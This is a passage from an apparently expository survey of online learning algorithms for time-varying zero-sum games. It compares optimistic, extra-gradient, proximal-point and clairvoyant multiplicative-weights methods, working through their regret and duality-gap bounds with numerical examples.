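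| Dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret | $\min\{\sqrt{(1+V_T)(1+P^*_T)} + P^*_T,\; 1 + W_T\}$ | constant |
| Total gap | $\min\{T^{3/4}(1+Q_T)^{1/4},\; T^{1/2}(1 + Q_T^{3/2} + P^*_T Q_T)^{1/2}\}$ | $\sqrt T$ |

A player using the algorithm also has regret of order at most $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, no matter how the opponent plays or how the game changes.

In the two-phase game, the matrix changes once, and the largest change in any entry is 2, so $V_T = 4$. Only the y-player has to change strategy to stay at equilibrium, from a fair coin to the first column, so $P^*_T = 1$. Every matrix is 1 away from the average, so $W_T = T$, but the bounds can use $P^*_T$ instead. Both players' regrets are therefore still nearly constant, and the total gap is still of order $\sqrt T$. If the players of matching pennies swap roles every round, the equilibrium stays the same, but $V_T$ is about $4T$.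 The regret bound then rises to the worst-case order of $\sqrt T$, and the bound on the total gap grows in proportion to $T$, which makes it useless.

The equilibrium can also move much more than the payoffs. If the payoff is $\varepsilon a$ and $\varepsilon$ changes sign every round, the x-player's equilibrium strategy jumps between its two actions, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The algorithm therefore needs several measures of change.

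The proof first bounds how much the players move. Zhang and colleagues compare both players with each round's equilibrium, which makes the sum of their dynamic regrets non-negative. The negative terms in the upper bound therefore can't exceed the positive ones in total, so the sum of squared movements is at most of the order shown in the table for dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret. In a fixed game, this sum is nearly constant.

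The authors leave open whether their bounds are the best possible. In a fixed game, independent learners can improve on a total gap of $\sqrt T$, since Cai and colleagues' running averages achieve order $\log T$. But that method amplifies changes in the payoffs by a factor that grows with $t$, so it doesn't give a better bound for changing games.

### Following a moving comparison

A different approach is to bound the dynamic duality gap for every comparison sequence at once. This gap is the sum of the two players' dynamic regrets, so each player can run a good single-learner algorithm. Meng and colleagues use ADER, a 2018 algorithm that also combines several learners with different step sizes. ADER keeps one player's dynamic regret to order $\sqrt{(1+P_T)T}$, up to logarithms, without requiring the path length $P_T$ in advance. The classic bound for ordinary gradient steps is $(1+P_T)\sqrt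 T$. With a path length of 200 over 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the classic bound is about 20,000, which is more than the number of rounds. ADER's is about 1,400. If both players run ADER independently, their dynamic duality gap is also of order $\sqrt{(1+P_T)T}$.

In the worst case, no pair of learners can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. We can see why from the coin tosses in the single-learner lower bound. If we divide 10,000 tosses into 100 blocks of 100, the face that comes up more often in a block beats any learner by about 8 pennies on average in that block. A comparison sequence that switches to the right face at the start of each block therefore wins about 800 pennies more than the learner, compared with 80 for one fixed face. With $K$ blocks, the advantage is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, and the path length is at most about $2K$.

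To turn this into a lower bound for two players, Meng and Liu use payoffs of the form $\alpha_t(x) - \beta_t(y)$. Each player then faces a separate problem that the other can't influence. A planner who controlled both players would do no better, because all the difficulty comes from the unpredictable payoffs. The lower bound therefore isn't an argument against independent learning in particular. It also doesn't show that independent learners must have a large gap in a stable game, where an adversary can't make the payoffs unpredictable.

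The upper bound has its own weakness in stable games. Bounding the total gap requires a comparison sequence that follows each player's best response, and Meng and colleagues call the length of this path $C_T$. The corresponding path for a single learner depends only on the environment, but $C_T$ also depends on the players' algorithms, because each player's best response depends on what the opponent plays.

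The four-round cycle had a long best-response path in a fixed game, and the path can also be long when the players are converging. Optimistic gradient steps on $f(x, y) = xy$ with $\eta = 0.1$ spiral towards the saddle point, circling it about once every 62 rounds. Each player's strategy changes sign twice per circuit, and each change makes the opponent's best response jump from one end of the interval to the other, a distance of 2. The best-response path therefore grows by 8 per circuit and reaches about 1,280 after 10,000 rounds. If a pair of ADER learners circled in the same way, the bound $\sqrt{(1+C_T)T}$ would be about 3,600 before constants and logarithms, although the total gap of such play stays below 150.

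Strong curvature removes these jumps, and then even plain independent learners can follow a moving equilibrium. Liu, Yan and colleagues prove that with strongly convex-strongly concave, smooth payoffs and a small enough constant step, gradient descent-ascent shrinks the distance to the current equilibrium by a fixed factor each round. If the equilibrium's movement per round goes to zero, so does their forgetting-factor score. Take the payoff

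$$f_t(x, y) = \tfrac12(x - x_t^*)^2 - \tfrac12(y - y_t^*)^2 + (x - x_t^*)(y - y_t^*).$$

With a step size of $1/2$, each update halves the squared distance to $(x_t^*, y_t^*)$. If the equilibrium then moves by at most $v$ per round, the players eventually stay within about $3.4v$ of it, without prediction or joint computation.

### When the last round is the wrong guess

Bilinear games have no curvature to pull the players towards equilibrium, so independent learners rely on optimistic updates, which assume that the next round's losses will resemble the last round's. In *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games*, Feng, Fu and colleagues (2023) give a game that breaks this assumption. The payoff is $x(y_1 - y_2)$ in odd rounds and $-x(y_1 - y_2)$ in even rounds, and the strategies are unconstrained. Although the two versions have the same equilibria, the strategies of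 optimistic gradient players diverge exponentially at every step size.

The simpler payoff $f_t = \sigma_t\, xy$, where $\sigma_t$ alternates between $1$ and $-1$, behaves in the same way and is easier to calculate. The optimistic steps become

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\sigma_t(2y_t + y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\sigma_t(2x_t + x_{t-1}).$$

In the fixed game, the brackets had minus signs, which tilted each step inwards. Now the prediction has the wrong sign and pushes the players outwards. The factor $\mu$ by which the strategies grow over two rounds satisfies

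$$\mu^2 - (1 + 4\eta^2)\mu + \eta^2 = 0.$$

At $\mu = 1$ the left-hand side is $-3\eta^2$, which is negative, so one solution is always greater than 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 1.5% per round in the long run. Under plain gradient steps it grows by 0.5% per round, so in this game optimism is worse than making no prediction.

A better prediction fixes the problem without coordination. If each player predicts that its losses will repeat those of two rounds ago, then for $\eta = 0.1$ the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% per round, as fast as with optimistic steps in the fixed game. To make this prediction, each player needs only its own observed losses and the period. The divergence in this example therefore comes from a bad shared prediction, not from the players' independence.

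Feng and colleagues prove that another method, extra-gradient, converges exponentially in every periodic bilinear game whose rounds share an equilibrium, if the step is small enough. Extra-gradient takes a trial step, evaluates the payoffs there, and uses the result to take the real step from the original point:

$$x_{t+\frac12} = x_t - \eta A_t y_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta A_t y_{t+\frac12},$$

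with the matching steps for the y-player. On $\sigma_t xy$, each full step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$, whichever sign $\sigma_t$ has. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance shrinks by 0.5% every round. Feng and colleagues also ran both methods on a game with three different matrices in rotation. Extra-gradient converged and optimistic gradient diverged. *Extra-gradient* also keeps its advantage when the strategy sets have edges, as *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) proves.

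However, the players being compared have different information. To calculate $A_t y_{t+\frac12}$, the x-player needs to know its losses in the current game against a trial strategy that the y-player never played. The players would have to exchange their trial strategies and see the whole matrix, or play the same game again before it changed. Optimistic learners need neither, since they reuse the losses they already have.

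Optimistic updates do work in games that settle down. Feng and colleagues consider matrices $A_t = A + B_t$, where the disturbance $B_t$ fades away. Optimistic gradient steps converge to an equilibrium of $A$ if the sizes of the disturbances have a finite sum, which is true when they shrink like $1/t^{1.1}$ but not when they shrink like $1/t$. Extra-gradient converges as long as the disturbances go to zero.

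All these periodic games have a fixed equilibrium. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2024), in *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium*, study games whose equilibrium moves. Their players use plain gradient descent-ascent in continuous time, which circles a fixed equilibrium at a constant distance. If the equilibrium swings back and forth, the result depends on how its frequency compares with the players' natural circling frequency. When the two match, each swing pushes the players a little further out. Fujimoto and colleagues compare the learners to a pendulum without friction, which swings wider when pushed in time with its motion.

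The first proof covers two-action games in which the learners circle the equilibrium at a constant frequency. If the game changes at that same frequency, their distance from equilibrium grows in proportion to time, and even their average strategies fail to converge. At any other frequency, the strategies follow complicated but bounded paths, and their averages converge to the equilibrium of the average game. In the paper's matching pennies example, the equilibrium probabilities swing by only $1/40$ around one half. By the growth formula, if the frequencies match, players who start with fair coins reach the edge of the strategy set in about four and a half cycles. In two-action games where the circling frequency also varies, the average strategies generally diverge whenever the average circling frequency is a whole-number multiple of the game's frequency. The paper's simulations show the same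 effect with more actions and with limits on the strategies.

These results concern plain learners and don't show that optimistic ones would diverge. An optimistic update shrinks the circles, as friction would. On the $xy$ game with a step of 0.1, a matching swing of the equilibrium would make the strategies, away from the edges, swing about ten times as far as the equilibrium does, but their swing would stay bounded. The players would stay near equilibrium on average but still have a sizeable gap in most rounds.

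### Learning against a best responder

The two players can use different kinds of learning rules. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games*, let the x-player use mirror descent, the family that includes Hedge and gradient steps, while the y-player always chooses a best response to $x_t$. Even without optimism, the x-player's strategies approach optimal play in periodic games where its equilibrium strategy stays the same, including games in which a pair of optimistic learners fails.

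The best responder works because it turns the game into ordinary minimisation for the x-player. The x-player's loss in round $t$ is now

$$F_t(x) = \max_{y \in Y} f_t(x, y),$$

a convex function that doesn't depend on what the y-player has learned. In the game that alternates between $xy$ and $-xy$, with strategies between $-1$ and $1$, both versions give $F_t(x) = |x|$. The payoffs change sign every round, but the x-player sees the same simple problem each time and moves towards 0. The circling disappears because the y-player no longer lags behind.

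Zhang, Guo and colleagues measure the x-player's progress by how far $F_t(x_t)$ is above its minimum. With steps of size $1/\lambda_t$, this difference shrinks faster than $\lambda_t/t$. The step sizes must shrink, and they must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. For step sizes of the form $t^{-c}$, this means $1/2 < c \le 1$, so the guaranteed rate is always slower than $1/\sqrt t$. The theorem also covers games whose disturbances fade like any negative power of $t$, even those that fade too slowly for Feng and colleagues' theorem on optimistic steps. In simulations with a random 100-by-200 matrix and fading disturbances, both Hedge and gradient steps converged when the step size shrank suitably, but not when it was constant.

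The guarantee covers only the x-player. In the alternating game, a best responder plays $1$ or $-1$ whenever $x_t$ is nonzero, so the duality gap $|x_t| + |y_t|$ stays above 1 and the total gap grows at least in proportion to $T$. The y-player also has a large advantage over an ordinary learner because it sees both $x_t$ and the current matrix before choosing its strategy. In the usual protocol, neither player knows $f_t$ before the round. A y-player who used the previous round's matrix in the alternating game would choose the worst possible response every time.

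## Solving for both strategies at once from a shared prediction

A predictor $h_t$ predicts the whole payoff function, but each player needs a prediction of its own losses. The x-player's losses are $f_t(\cdot, y_t)$, so the natural prediction is $h_t(\cdot, y_t)$. However, the y-player hasn't chosen $y_t$ yet, and would need to know $x_t$ to use $h_t$ in the same way. Meng and colleagues encounter this circularity when they consider giving each player a separate optimistic algorithm.

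The x-player could use the opponent's last strategy instead and predict $h_t(\cdot, y_{t-1})$. The error is then

$$f_t(x, y_t) - h_t(x, y_{t-1}) = \big[f_t(x, y_t) - h_t(x, y_t)\big] + \big[h_t(x, y_t) - h_t(x, y_{t-1})\big].$$

The first bracket is at most the prediction error $\rho(f_t, h_t)$. The second comes from the opponent's movement and remains even if $h_t$ is exactly right. Independent optimistic learners face this second error even in a fixed game, and the cancellation argument shows that it adds little to their regret. But the opponent's movement rules out a bound that depends on prediction error alone. In the four-round cycle in matching pennies, the y-player switches faces every second round, and each switch changes the x-player's losses by up to 2, so the changes add up to about $T$ even though the game is fixed.

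### Playing the predicted equilibrium

The simplest way out is for the players to choose $x_t$ and $y_t$ together, as a saddle point of $h_t$. Writing $\rho$ for $\rho(f_t, h_t)$, we then have, for every $u$ and $v$,

$$f_t(x_t, v) \le h_t(x_t, v) + \rho \le h_t(x_t, y_t) + \rho, \qquad f_t(u, y_t) \ge h_t(u, y_t) - \rho \ge h_t(x_t, y_t) - \rho.$$

In each chain, the first step uses the definition of $\rho$, and the second holds because neither player can gain by leaving a saddle point of $h_t$. Subtracting one chain from the other gives

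$$\mathrm{gap}_t \le 2\rho(f_t, h_t).$$

If the players use the last payoff function as the predictor, they solve the game they have just seen, so the gap in a fixed game is zero from the second round on. The gap also stays small when the game changes slowly. If no matrix entry changes by more than 0.001 per round, the total gap over 10,000 rounds is at most about 20. A sudden shift of 0.01 adds at most 0.02 to one round's gap, however late it occurs, whereas the running-average method amplifies late shifts.

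The players don't have to communicate if they have the same prediction $h_t$. Each can solve $h_t$ alone, because in a zero-sum game, combining the x-player's half of one saddle point with the y-player's half of another always gives a saddle point.

The weakness is that the players rely entirely on the prediction. Take $f_t(x, y) = c_t x$, with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, where $c_t$ is $1$ in odd rounds and $-1$ in even rounds. The y-player has no influence. The saddle point of $f_{t-1}$ has $x = -c_{t-1} = c_t$, so the x-player loses $c_t^2 = 1$ in every round after the first. A fixed strategy loses $x$ and $-x$ in turn, which adds up to about 0. After 10,000 rounds the x-player's regret is about 10,000, whereas ordinary gradient steps would keep it to order $\sqrt T$. The bound of $2\rho$ still holds, but $\rho$ is 2 in every round, so the bound is useless.

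### A penalty for moving far

To limit the damage, the players can add a proximal term, which is a penalty for moving far from a reference point. Meng and colleagues give each player an anchor, $\tilde x_t$ or $\tilde y_t$, and a learning rate, $\eta_t$ or $\gamma_t$. Let $B$ be a distance measure of the kind used in mirror descent, such as half the squared Euclidean distance. The penalties are then $r_t(x) = B(x, \tilde x_t)/\eta_t$ for the x-player and $s_t(y) = B(y, \tilde y_t)/\gamma_t$ for the y-player. Before the round, the players solve one joint minimax problem. They choose $(x_t, y_t)$ as the saddle point of

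$$h_t(x, y) + r_t(x) - s_t(y).$$

After seeing $f_t$, each player updates its own anchor. The x-player's new anchor $\tilde x_{t+1}$ minimises $f_t(x, y_t) + r_t(x)$ over $x$, and the y-player's new anchor $\tilde y_{t+1}$ maximises $f_t(x_t, y) - s_t(y)$ over $y$.

The penalties add curvature, so the joint problem has exactly one solution. At that solution, $x_t$ minimises $h_t(\cdot, y_t)$ plus the x-player's penalty, where $y_t$ is the strategy the y-player actually plays. Each player therefore makes the same move as an optimistic learner who knew the opponent's next strategy.

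Only the step before the round is joint. The anchors move after the round, when both players know $x_t$ and $y_t$, so neither anchor's update depends on the other's. Meng and Liu considered moving the anchors jointly too, to the saddle point of $f_t$ with the same penalties. This would introduce $f_t(\tilde x_{t+1}, \tilde y_{t+1})$, the payoff of a pair that nobody played, and they found no way to relate it to the duality gap.

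In the alternating game, suppose the x-player starts with its anchor at 0, uses half the squared distance as the penalty, and keeps $\eta = 0.01$. The anchor then alternates between $0$ and $-0.01$, and the strategy between $0.01$ and $-0.02$. The x-player loses $0.01$ and $0.02$ in turn, so its total loss over 10,000 rounds is about 150 instead of 10,000. With no prediction it would have lost about 50, so the misleading prediction triples the loss but doesn't change its order.

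A step this small keeps the players from taking full advantage of good predictions, because the penalty limits how far they move even when $h_t$ is right. They need large steps while the predictions are good and smaller ones once errors accumulate.

### Learning rates that respond to errors

Meng and colleagues set the x-player's rate to

$$\eta_t = \frac{L(D_X + \lambda)}{\epsilon + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \nu_\tau}.$$

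Here $D_X$ is the diameter of $X$, $L$ limits how fast $B$ can change, and $\epsilon > 0$ keeps the first rate finite. The number $\lambda$ is an upper limit, fixed in advance, on the path length of the x-player's comparison sequence. The measured error is

$$\nu_t = \big[f_t(x_t, y_t) - h_t(x_t, y_t)\big] - \big[f_t(\tilde x_{t+1}, y_t) - h_t(\tilde x_{t+1}, y_t)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta_t} B(\tilde x_{t+1}, x_t).$$

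This compares the prediction error at the x-player's strategy $x_t$ with the error at the new anchor, which is the strategy the x-player would have played if it had known the true losses. A prediction error that is the same constant everywhere therefore cancels out. If $h_t$ is exactly right, the new anchor equals $x_t$, so $\nu_t = 0$ and the learning rate does not change. The y-player sets $\gamma_t$ in the same way, with its own limit $\mu$.

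For comparison sequences within these limits, the dynamic duality gap is then of order at most

$$\min\Big\{\sum_{t=1}^T \rho(f_t, h_t),\; \sqrt{(1 + \lambda + \mu)\,T}\Big\}.$$

With the constants from the proof, the prediction-error bound for the pair is $2\epsilon + 8\sum_t \rho(f_t, h_t)$. In a fixed game where the players predict the last payoff, only the first round contributes to the sum, so the bound doesn't grow with $T$. Playing the predicted equilibrium without the penalty had a bound of $2\sum_t \rho(f_t, h_t)$. The penalty makes the bound about four times as large, but the players also have a guarantee of order $\sqrt T$ when the predictions are bad.

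In the alternating game with $\lambda = 0$, the learning rate falls roughly like $1/\sqrt t$. The x-player loses about 300 over 10,000 rounds, twice as much as with the fixed learning rate of $0.01$, but the decreasing rate can be set without knowing $T$.

Choosing $\lambda$ and $\mu$ is awkward. The prediction-error bound doesn't contain them, so the players can set them in proportion to $T$ and cover every comparison sequence, including the best responses that define the total gap. But the other bound then grows in proportion to $T$ as well, and the worst-case protection is gone. With small limits, the $\sqrt T$ protection remains, but neither bound covers long comparison sequences. (Meng and colleagues later avoid this choice by combining the joint step with a pair of ADER learners.)

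Large limits also change how the players behave. When the prediction is exact, comparing the joint problem's value at $(x_t, v)$ and $(u, y_t)$ gives

$$f_t(x_t, v) - f_t(u, y_t) \le \frac{1}{\eta_t} B(u, \tilde x_t) + \frac{1}{\gamma_t} B(v, \tilde y_t).$$

If both strategies lie between $-1$ and $1$, each $B$ is at most 2. With both rates at 10,000, the duality gap is at most $0.0004$ per round, or 4 over 10,000 rounds. So in a fixed game, the method guarantees a constant total gap by taking steps so large that the players almost solve the game in each round.

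### Why both bounds hold

It is enough to follow the x-player, since the dynamic duality gap is the sum of the two players' dynamic regrets. Against a comparison strategy $u_t$, the x-player's regret in round $t$ splits into

$$f_t(x_t, y_t) - f_t(u_t, y_t) = E_t + \big[h_t(x_t, y_t) - h_t(\tilde x_{t+1}, y_t)\big] + \big[f_t(\tilde x_{t+1}, y_t) - f_t(u_t, y_t)\big],$$

where $E_t$ is the difference between the two prediction errors in $\nu_t$.

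The joint step makes $x_t$ the minimiser of $h_t(\cdot, y_t)$ plus a penalty, so convexity gives

$$h_t(x_t, y_t) - h_t(\tilde x_{t+1}, y_t) \le \frac{1}{\eta_t}\big(B(\tilde x_{t+1}, \tilde x_t) - B(\tilde x_{t+1}, x_t) - B(x_t, \tilde x_t)\big).$$

This is the step that would fail if the x-player had guessed the opponent's strategy, because $x_t$ would then minimise the wrong function. The anchor update gives a similar inequality with the true payoffs:

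$$f_t(\tilde x_{t+1}, y_t) - f_t(u_t, y_t) \le \frac{1}{\eta_t}\big(B(u_t, \tilde x_t) - B(u_t, \tilde x_{t+1}) - B(\tilde x_{t+1}, \tilde x_t)\big).$$

When we add the two, $B(\tilde x_{t+1}, \tilde x_t)$ cancels. Dropping the negative term $-B(x_t, \tilde x_t)/\eta_t$ as well leaves

$$f_t(x_t, y_t) - f_t(u_t, y_t) \le \nu_t + \frac{1}{\eta_t}\big(B(u_t, \tilde x_t) - B(u_t, \tilde x_{t+1})\big).$$

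If $u_t$ never changes, the distances nearly cancel between neighbouring rounds. Each time $u_t$ moves, it adds at most $L/\eta_t$ times the distance moved. Over the whole game, with $P^u_T$ for the path length of the sequence,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_t, y_t) - f_t(u_t, y_t)\big) \le \frac{L(D_X + P^u_T)}{\eta_T} + \sum_{t=1}^T \nu_t \le \epsilon + 2\sum_{t=1}^T \nu_t.$$

The last inequality follows from the choice of learning rate as long as $P^u_T \le \lambda$. If the true path is longer than $\lambda$, the first term grows by a factor of $(D_X + P^u_T)/(D_X + \lambda)$.

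The two bounds come from limiting $\nu_t$ in two ways. Since $\nu_t$ contains the prediction error at two points, it is at most $2\rho(f_t, h_t)$, which gives $\epsilon + 4\sum_t \rho(f_t, h_t)$ for this player. Alternatively, if no payoff or prediction has a slope above $G$, then $E_t$ is at most $2G$ times the distance $d$ between $x_t$ and $\tilde x_{t+1}$. The penalty subtracts at least $d^2/(2\eta_t)$, so $\nu_t \le 2\eta_t G^2$ whatever $d$ is.

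A large $\nu_t$ therefore requires a large learning rate, but every $\nu_t$ lowers the later rates. To make use of this, Meng and colleagues square the sum:

$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^T \nu_t\Big)^2 = \sum_{t=1}^T \nu_t^2 + 2\sum_{t=1}^T \nu_t \sum_{\tau < t} \nu_\tau \le \sum_{t=1}^T \nu_t^2 + 2\sum_{t=1}^T \nu_t\, \frac{L(D_X + \lambda)}{\eta_t}.$$

The learning rate cancels in the last sum because $\nu_t/\eta_t \le 2G^2$. Each term on the right is then at most a constant multiple of $1 + \lambda$, so $\sum_t \nu_t$ is of order $\sqrt{(1+\lambda)T}$.

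We also need $\nu_t \ge 0$, since otherwise the learning rate could rise again. The new anchor minimises the true payoff plus the penalty, so this sum is no larger there than at $x_t$. Combining this with the inequality for $h_t$ gives $\nu_t \ge 0$.

### The online proximal point methods

The method adapts implicit updates from single-player learning. An ordinary gradient learner replaces the last loss with a linear approximation, while an implicit update minimises the last loss itself plus a penalty for moving. Meng and Liu trace implicit updates to Jean-Jacques Moreau's work of 1965, and their use in online learning to Kivinen and Warmuth in 1997. In 2021, Campolongo and Orabona proved that a single implicit learner's dynamic regret is at most on the order of the smaller of the total change in its loss functions and $\sqrt{(1+P)T}$, where $P$ is a preset limit on the path length. In 2022,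 Scroccaro and colleagues replaced the total change with the error of an arbitrary predictor.

The result doesn't extend to games when two such learners run side by side. The x-player's loss function is $f_t(\cdot, y_t)$, so its total change includes the opponent's movement, which brings back the original problem. *Proximal Point Method for Online Saddle Point Problem* (Meng and Liu, 2024) calls the joint update "crucial" for this reason. Separate implicit updates guarantee the worst-case bound, but not a bound that depends only on changes in the payoff function.

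Their first joint method, from 2023, had no separate anchors. Each new pair was the saddle point, over $u \in X$ and $v \in Y$, of the last payoff with penalties for leaving the current pair:

$$f_t(u, v) + \frac{B(u, x_t) - B(v, y_t)}{\eta_t}.$$

This already gave a constant dynamic duality gap in a fixed game for comparison sequences within a preset path length. Setting the learning rate was more difficult. The quantity that plays the role of $\nu_t$ can be negative here, and it depends on the next round's comparison strategies, which the players don't know yet, so Meng and Liu had to use a running maximum with a delay. The worst-case bound, $P + \sqrt{(1+P)T}$, also contained an extra $P$. This term doesn't change the bound's order for any sensible limit $P$, because a path on bounded sets can't be longer than a constant times $T$, which makes $P$ at most of order $\sqrt{PT}$.

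The optimistic version, with anchors and a free choice of $h_t$, removes these complications. In the 2024 paper, each player also tracks the path length of its own best responses and doubles its preset limit whenever the path length exceeds that limit.

The players can also predict periodic games by setting $h_t = f_{t-n}$, which makes the prediction error zero after the first $n$ rounds if the game's period divides $n$. Setting $n = 2$ works for fixed games and the alternating game $c_t x$, while $n = 4$ works for periods of 1, 2 and 4. A larger $n$ leaves more rounds unpredicted at the start and makes the players slower to react to a drifting game.

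For matrix games, Meng and Liu also give a finer bound. If the players predict $H_t$ and the true matrix is $A_t$, let $e_t = \|A_t - H_t\|$ be the size of the error. The dynamic duality gap is then of order at most

$$\min\Big\{\sum_{t=1}^T e_t,\; \sqrt{(1+P)\sum_{t=1}^T e_t^2}\Big\}.$$

Squaring the errors makes small ones count for much less. If every prediction is off by 0.01 for 10,000 rounds, the errors sum to 100, but for a fixed comparison the square root of the sum of their squares is only 1, ignoring constants. For the total gap, this advantage can disappear because $P$ may have to be as large as $T$.

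### The spiral in reverse

On $f(x, y) = xy$, with exact predictions and half the squared distance as the penalty, the joint step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_{t+1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}.$$

These are the simultaneous gradient steps with the new strategies on the right instead of the old ones. Solving for the old strategies gives $x_t = x_{t+1} + \eta y_{t+1}$ and $y_t = y_{t+1} - \eta x_{t+1}$. When we square both and add, the cross terms cancel, so

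$$x_t^2 + y_t^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2).$$

Each joint step therefore divides the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2}$, while the simultaneous step multiplies it by the same factor. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance falls to about 0.61 of its starting value after 100 rounds, so players who start at $(0.5, 0)$ are then about 0.30 from equilibrium. The total gap stays below 143 no matter how many rounds they play.

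At this step size, independent optimistic learners do almost as well as coordinated ones. From the same start, they were about 0.31 from equilibrium after 100 rounds, and their total gap stayed below 150.

The joint step has an advantage when steps are larger. Optimistic gradient steps converge on $xy$ only below $\eta \approx 0.577$, while the joint step converges for every $\eta$, and faster as $\eta$ grows. It divides the distance to the equilibrium by about 1.41 per round at $\eta = 1$ and by about 10 at $\eta = 10$. The adaptive rule benefits because it can choose large steps. If the players start at $(0.5, 0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = \mu = 0$, make no prediction in the first round, and predict the last payoff after that, the x-player's rate is 40 and the y-player's is about 6.8 from the second round on. The duality gap falls from 0.5 to 0.16 and then to 0.006, and the total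 gap over the whole game is about 0.67.

### Clairvoyant multiplicative weights

Piliouras, Sim and Skoulakis (2021), in *Beyond Time-Average Convergence*, apply the same idea to fixed games with finitely many actions. Plain Hedge updates each strategy with the losses from the round just played. Their rule, Clairvoyant multiplicative weights, uses the losses from the round about to be played:

$$x_{t+1}(j) \propto x_t(j)\, e^{-\eta (A y_{t+1})_j}, \qquad y_{t+1}(k) \propto y_t(k)\, e^{\eta (A^\top x_{t+1})_k}.$$

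The new strategies appear on both sides of the update equations, so the players have to solve for them together. In a zero-sum game, this update is the joint step with an exact prediction and Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty.

The regret bound takes one line. Put $p = x_t$, $q = x_{t+1}$ and $g = \ell_{t+1}$ into the identity behind the optimistic Hedge bound:

$$\eta\langle x_{t+1} - u, \ell_{t+1}\rangle = D(u\|x_t) - D(u\|x_{t+1}) - D(x_{t+1}\|x_t).$$

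If the x-player starts from the uniform strategy, summing over the rounds bounds its regret by $(\log m)/\eta$. There is no prediction error to cancel, so the bound holds for each player separately, with any number of players and even if the payoffs do not sum to zero.

In a two-player zero-sum game with payoffs between $-1$ and $1$ and learning rate $\eta = 1/2$, the sum of the regrets is at most $2(\log m + \log n)$. The bound for two independent optimistic Hedge players at the same rate was $2(\log m + \log n) + 1$, so knowing the exact next losses lowers the bound by 1.

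A higher learning rate $\eta$ would lower the regret further, but it can make the new strategies harder to compute. As $\eta$ goes to infinity, finding them becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete in general games and has no known efficient algorithm. When $\eta$ is small enough, a simple iteration works. The players start from any guess of the new strategies, compute each player's Hedge step against that guess, and use the results as the next guess. With $N$ players and payoffs between 0 and $V$, each pass multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most $\eta (N-1) V$. For two players with $V = 1$ and $\eta = 1/4$, ten passes reduce the error by a factor of at least a million.

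This also explains why the circularity is harmless at moderate rates. Each player's move depends on the other's, but each further layer of dependence has less effect than the one before.

*Clairvoyant Regret Minimization* (Farina, Kroer and colleagues, 2022) shows that the rule is a special case of the conceptual prox method, which Arkadi Nemirovski described in 2004. This lets them extend the rule to games with general convex strategy sets. They also improve the regret bound from order $N$ to order $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of players, and show that players can stop the iteration early. If the error in round $t$ is at most $1/t^2$, which takes on the order of $\log t$ passes, the errors add only a constant to regret.

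For convex-concave games, Nemirovski proved that two passes per round are enough for the same $1/T$ rate. With squared distance as the penalty, the two passes are the trial step and the real step of extra-gradient. Its factor of $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$ for the squared distance on $xy$ matches the first three terms of the exact joint step's factor,

$$\frac{1}{1+\eta^2} = 1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4 - \eta^6 + \cdots.$$

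*Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025) notes that either a central computer or the players themselves can find the joint strategies. But as with extra-gradient, players who see only their own losses can't run the passes in private. Piliouras and colleagues have them run the passes in the real game, where they play their trial strategies, observe the losses, and adjust, so every pass takes a round. The players keep their anchors fixed for a block of $\lceil \log T \rceil$ rounds, play the strategies they have reached by the end, and then move the anchors.

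The constant regret bound covers only the rounds in which the anchors move. With $\eta = 1/(2NV)$, each player's regret over those rounds is at most $12NV\log m$, or about 55 for two players with ten actions each and $V = 1$. In a game of 10,000 rounds with blocks of 14, the anchors move in only about 700 rounds. The other rounds are experiments, and the theorem doesn't bound the regret from them. Farina and colleagues therefore say that the separate version isn't a no-regret algorithm in the classic sense.

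This matters to players whose losses count in every round, but not to someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium, since they can discard the trial rounds. In general games, the remaining rounds approach, at a rate of $(\log T)/T$, a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of equilibrium in which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. Liu and colleagues, whose independent learners have constant regret over the whole game, say that the two guarantees aren't directly comparable.

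The separate version also gives up protection against opponents that run a different rule. Piliouras and colleagues accept this because they designed it for training, where every player runs the same rule. Suppose the x-player has two actions and the opponent knows the block schedule. In the rounds that move the anchor, the opponent gives both actions the same loss, so the anchor stays uniform. In all other rounds, the first action has loss 1 and the second has loss 0. The x-player starts every trial from the uniform anchor, so with $\eta = 1/4$ it always puts probability at least about 0.44 on the first action. Over 10,000 rounds in blocks of 14, its regret is about 4,100.

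## Keeping a worst-case guarantee when predictions fail

The joint step keeps the dynamic duality gap small when predictions are good, but it loses its worst-case protection if that bound has to cover every comparison sequence. Two independent ADER learners have the worst-case protection but no comparable guarantee for good predictions. Meng and colleagues combine the two methods to get whichever bound is smaller,

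$$\min\Big\{\sum_{t=1}^T \rho(f_t, h_t),\; \sqrt{(1+P_T)\,T}\Big\},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The players don't need to know in advance whether the predictions will be good.

### Why one more expert isn't enough

A single learner can get both guarantees quite easily. Zhao, Xie and colleagues, in *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning*, describe the usual way, which is to put several base learners, or experts, under a combining layer. If expert $i$ proposes $x_{t,i}$, the learner's dynamic regret splits into

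$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_t) - f_t(u_t)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_t) - f_t(x_{t,i})\big) + \sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_{t,i}) - f_t(u_t)\big).$$

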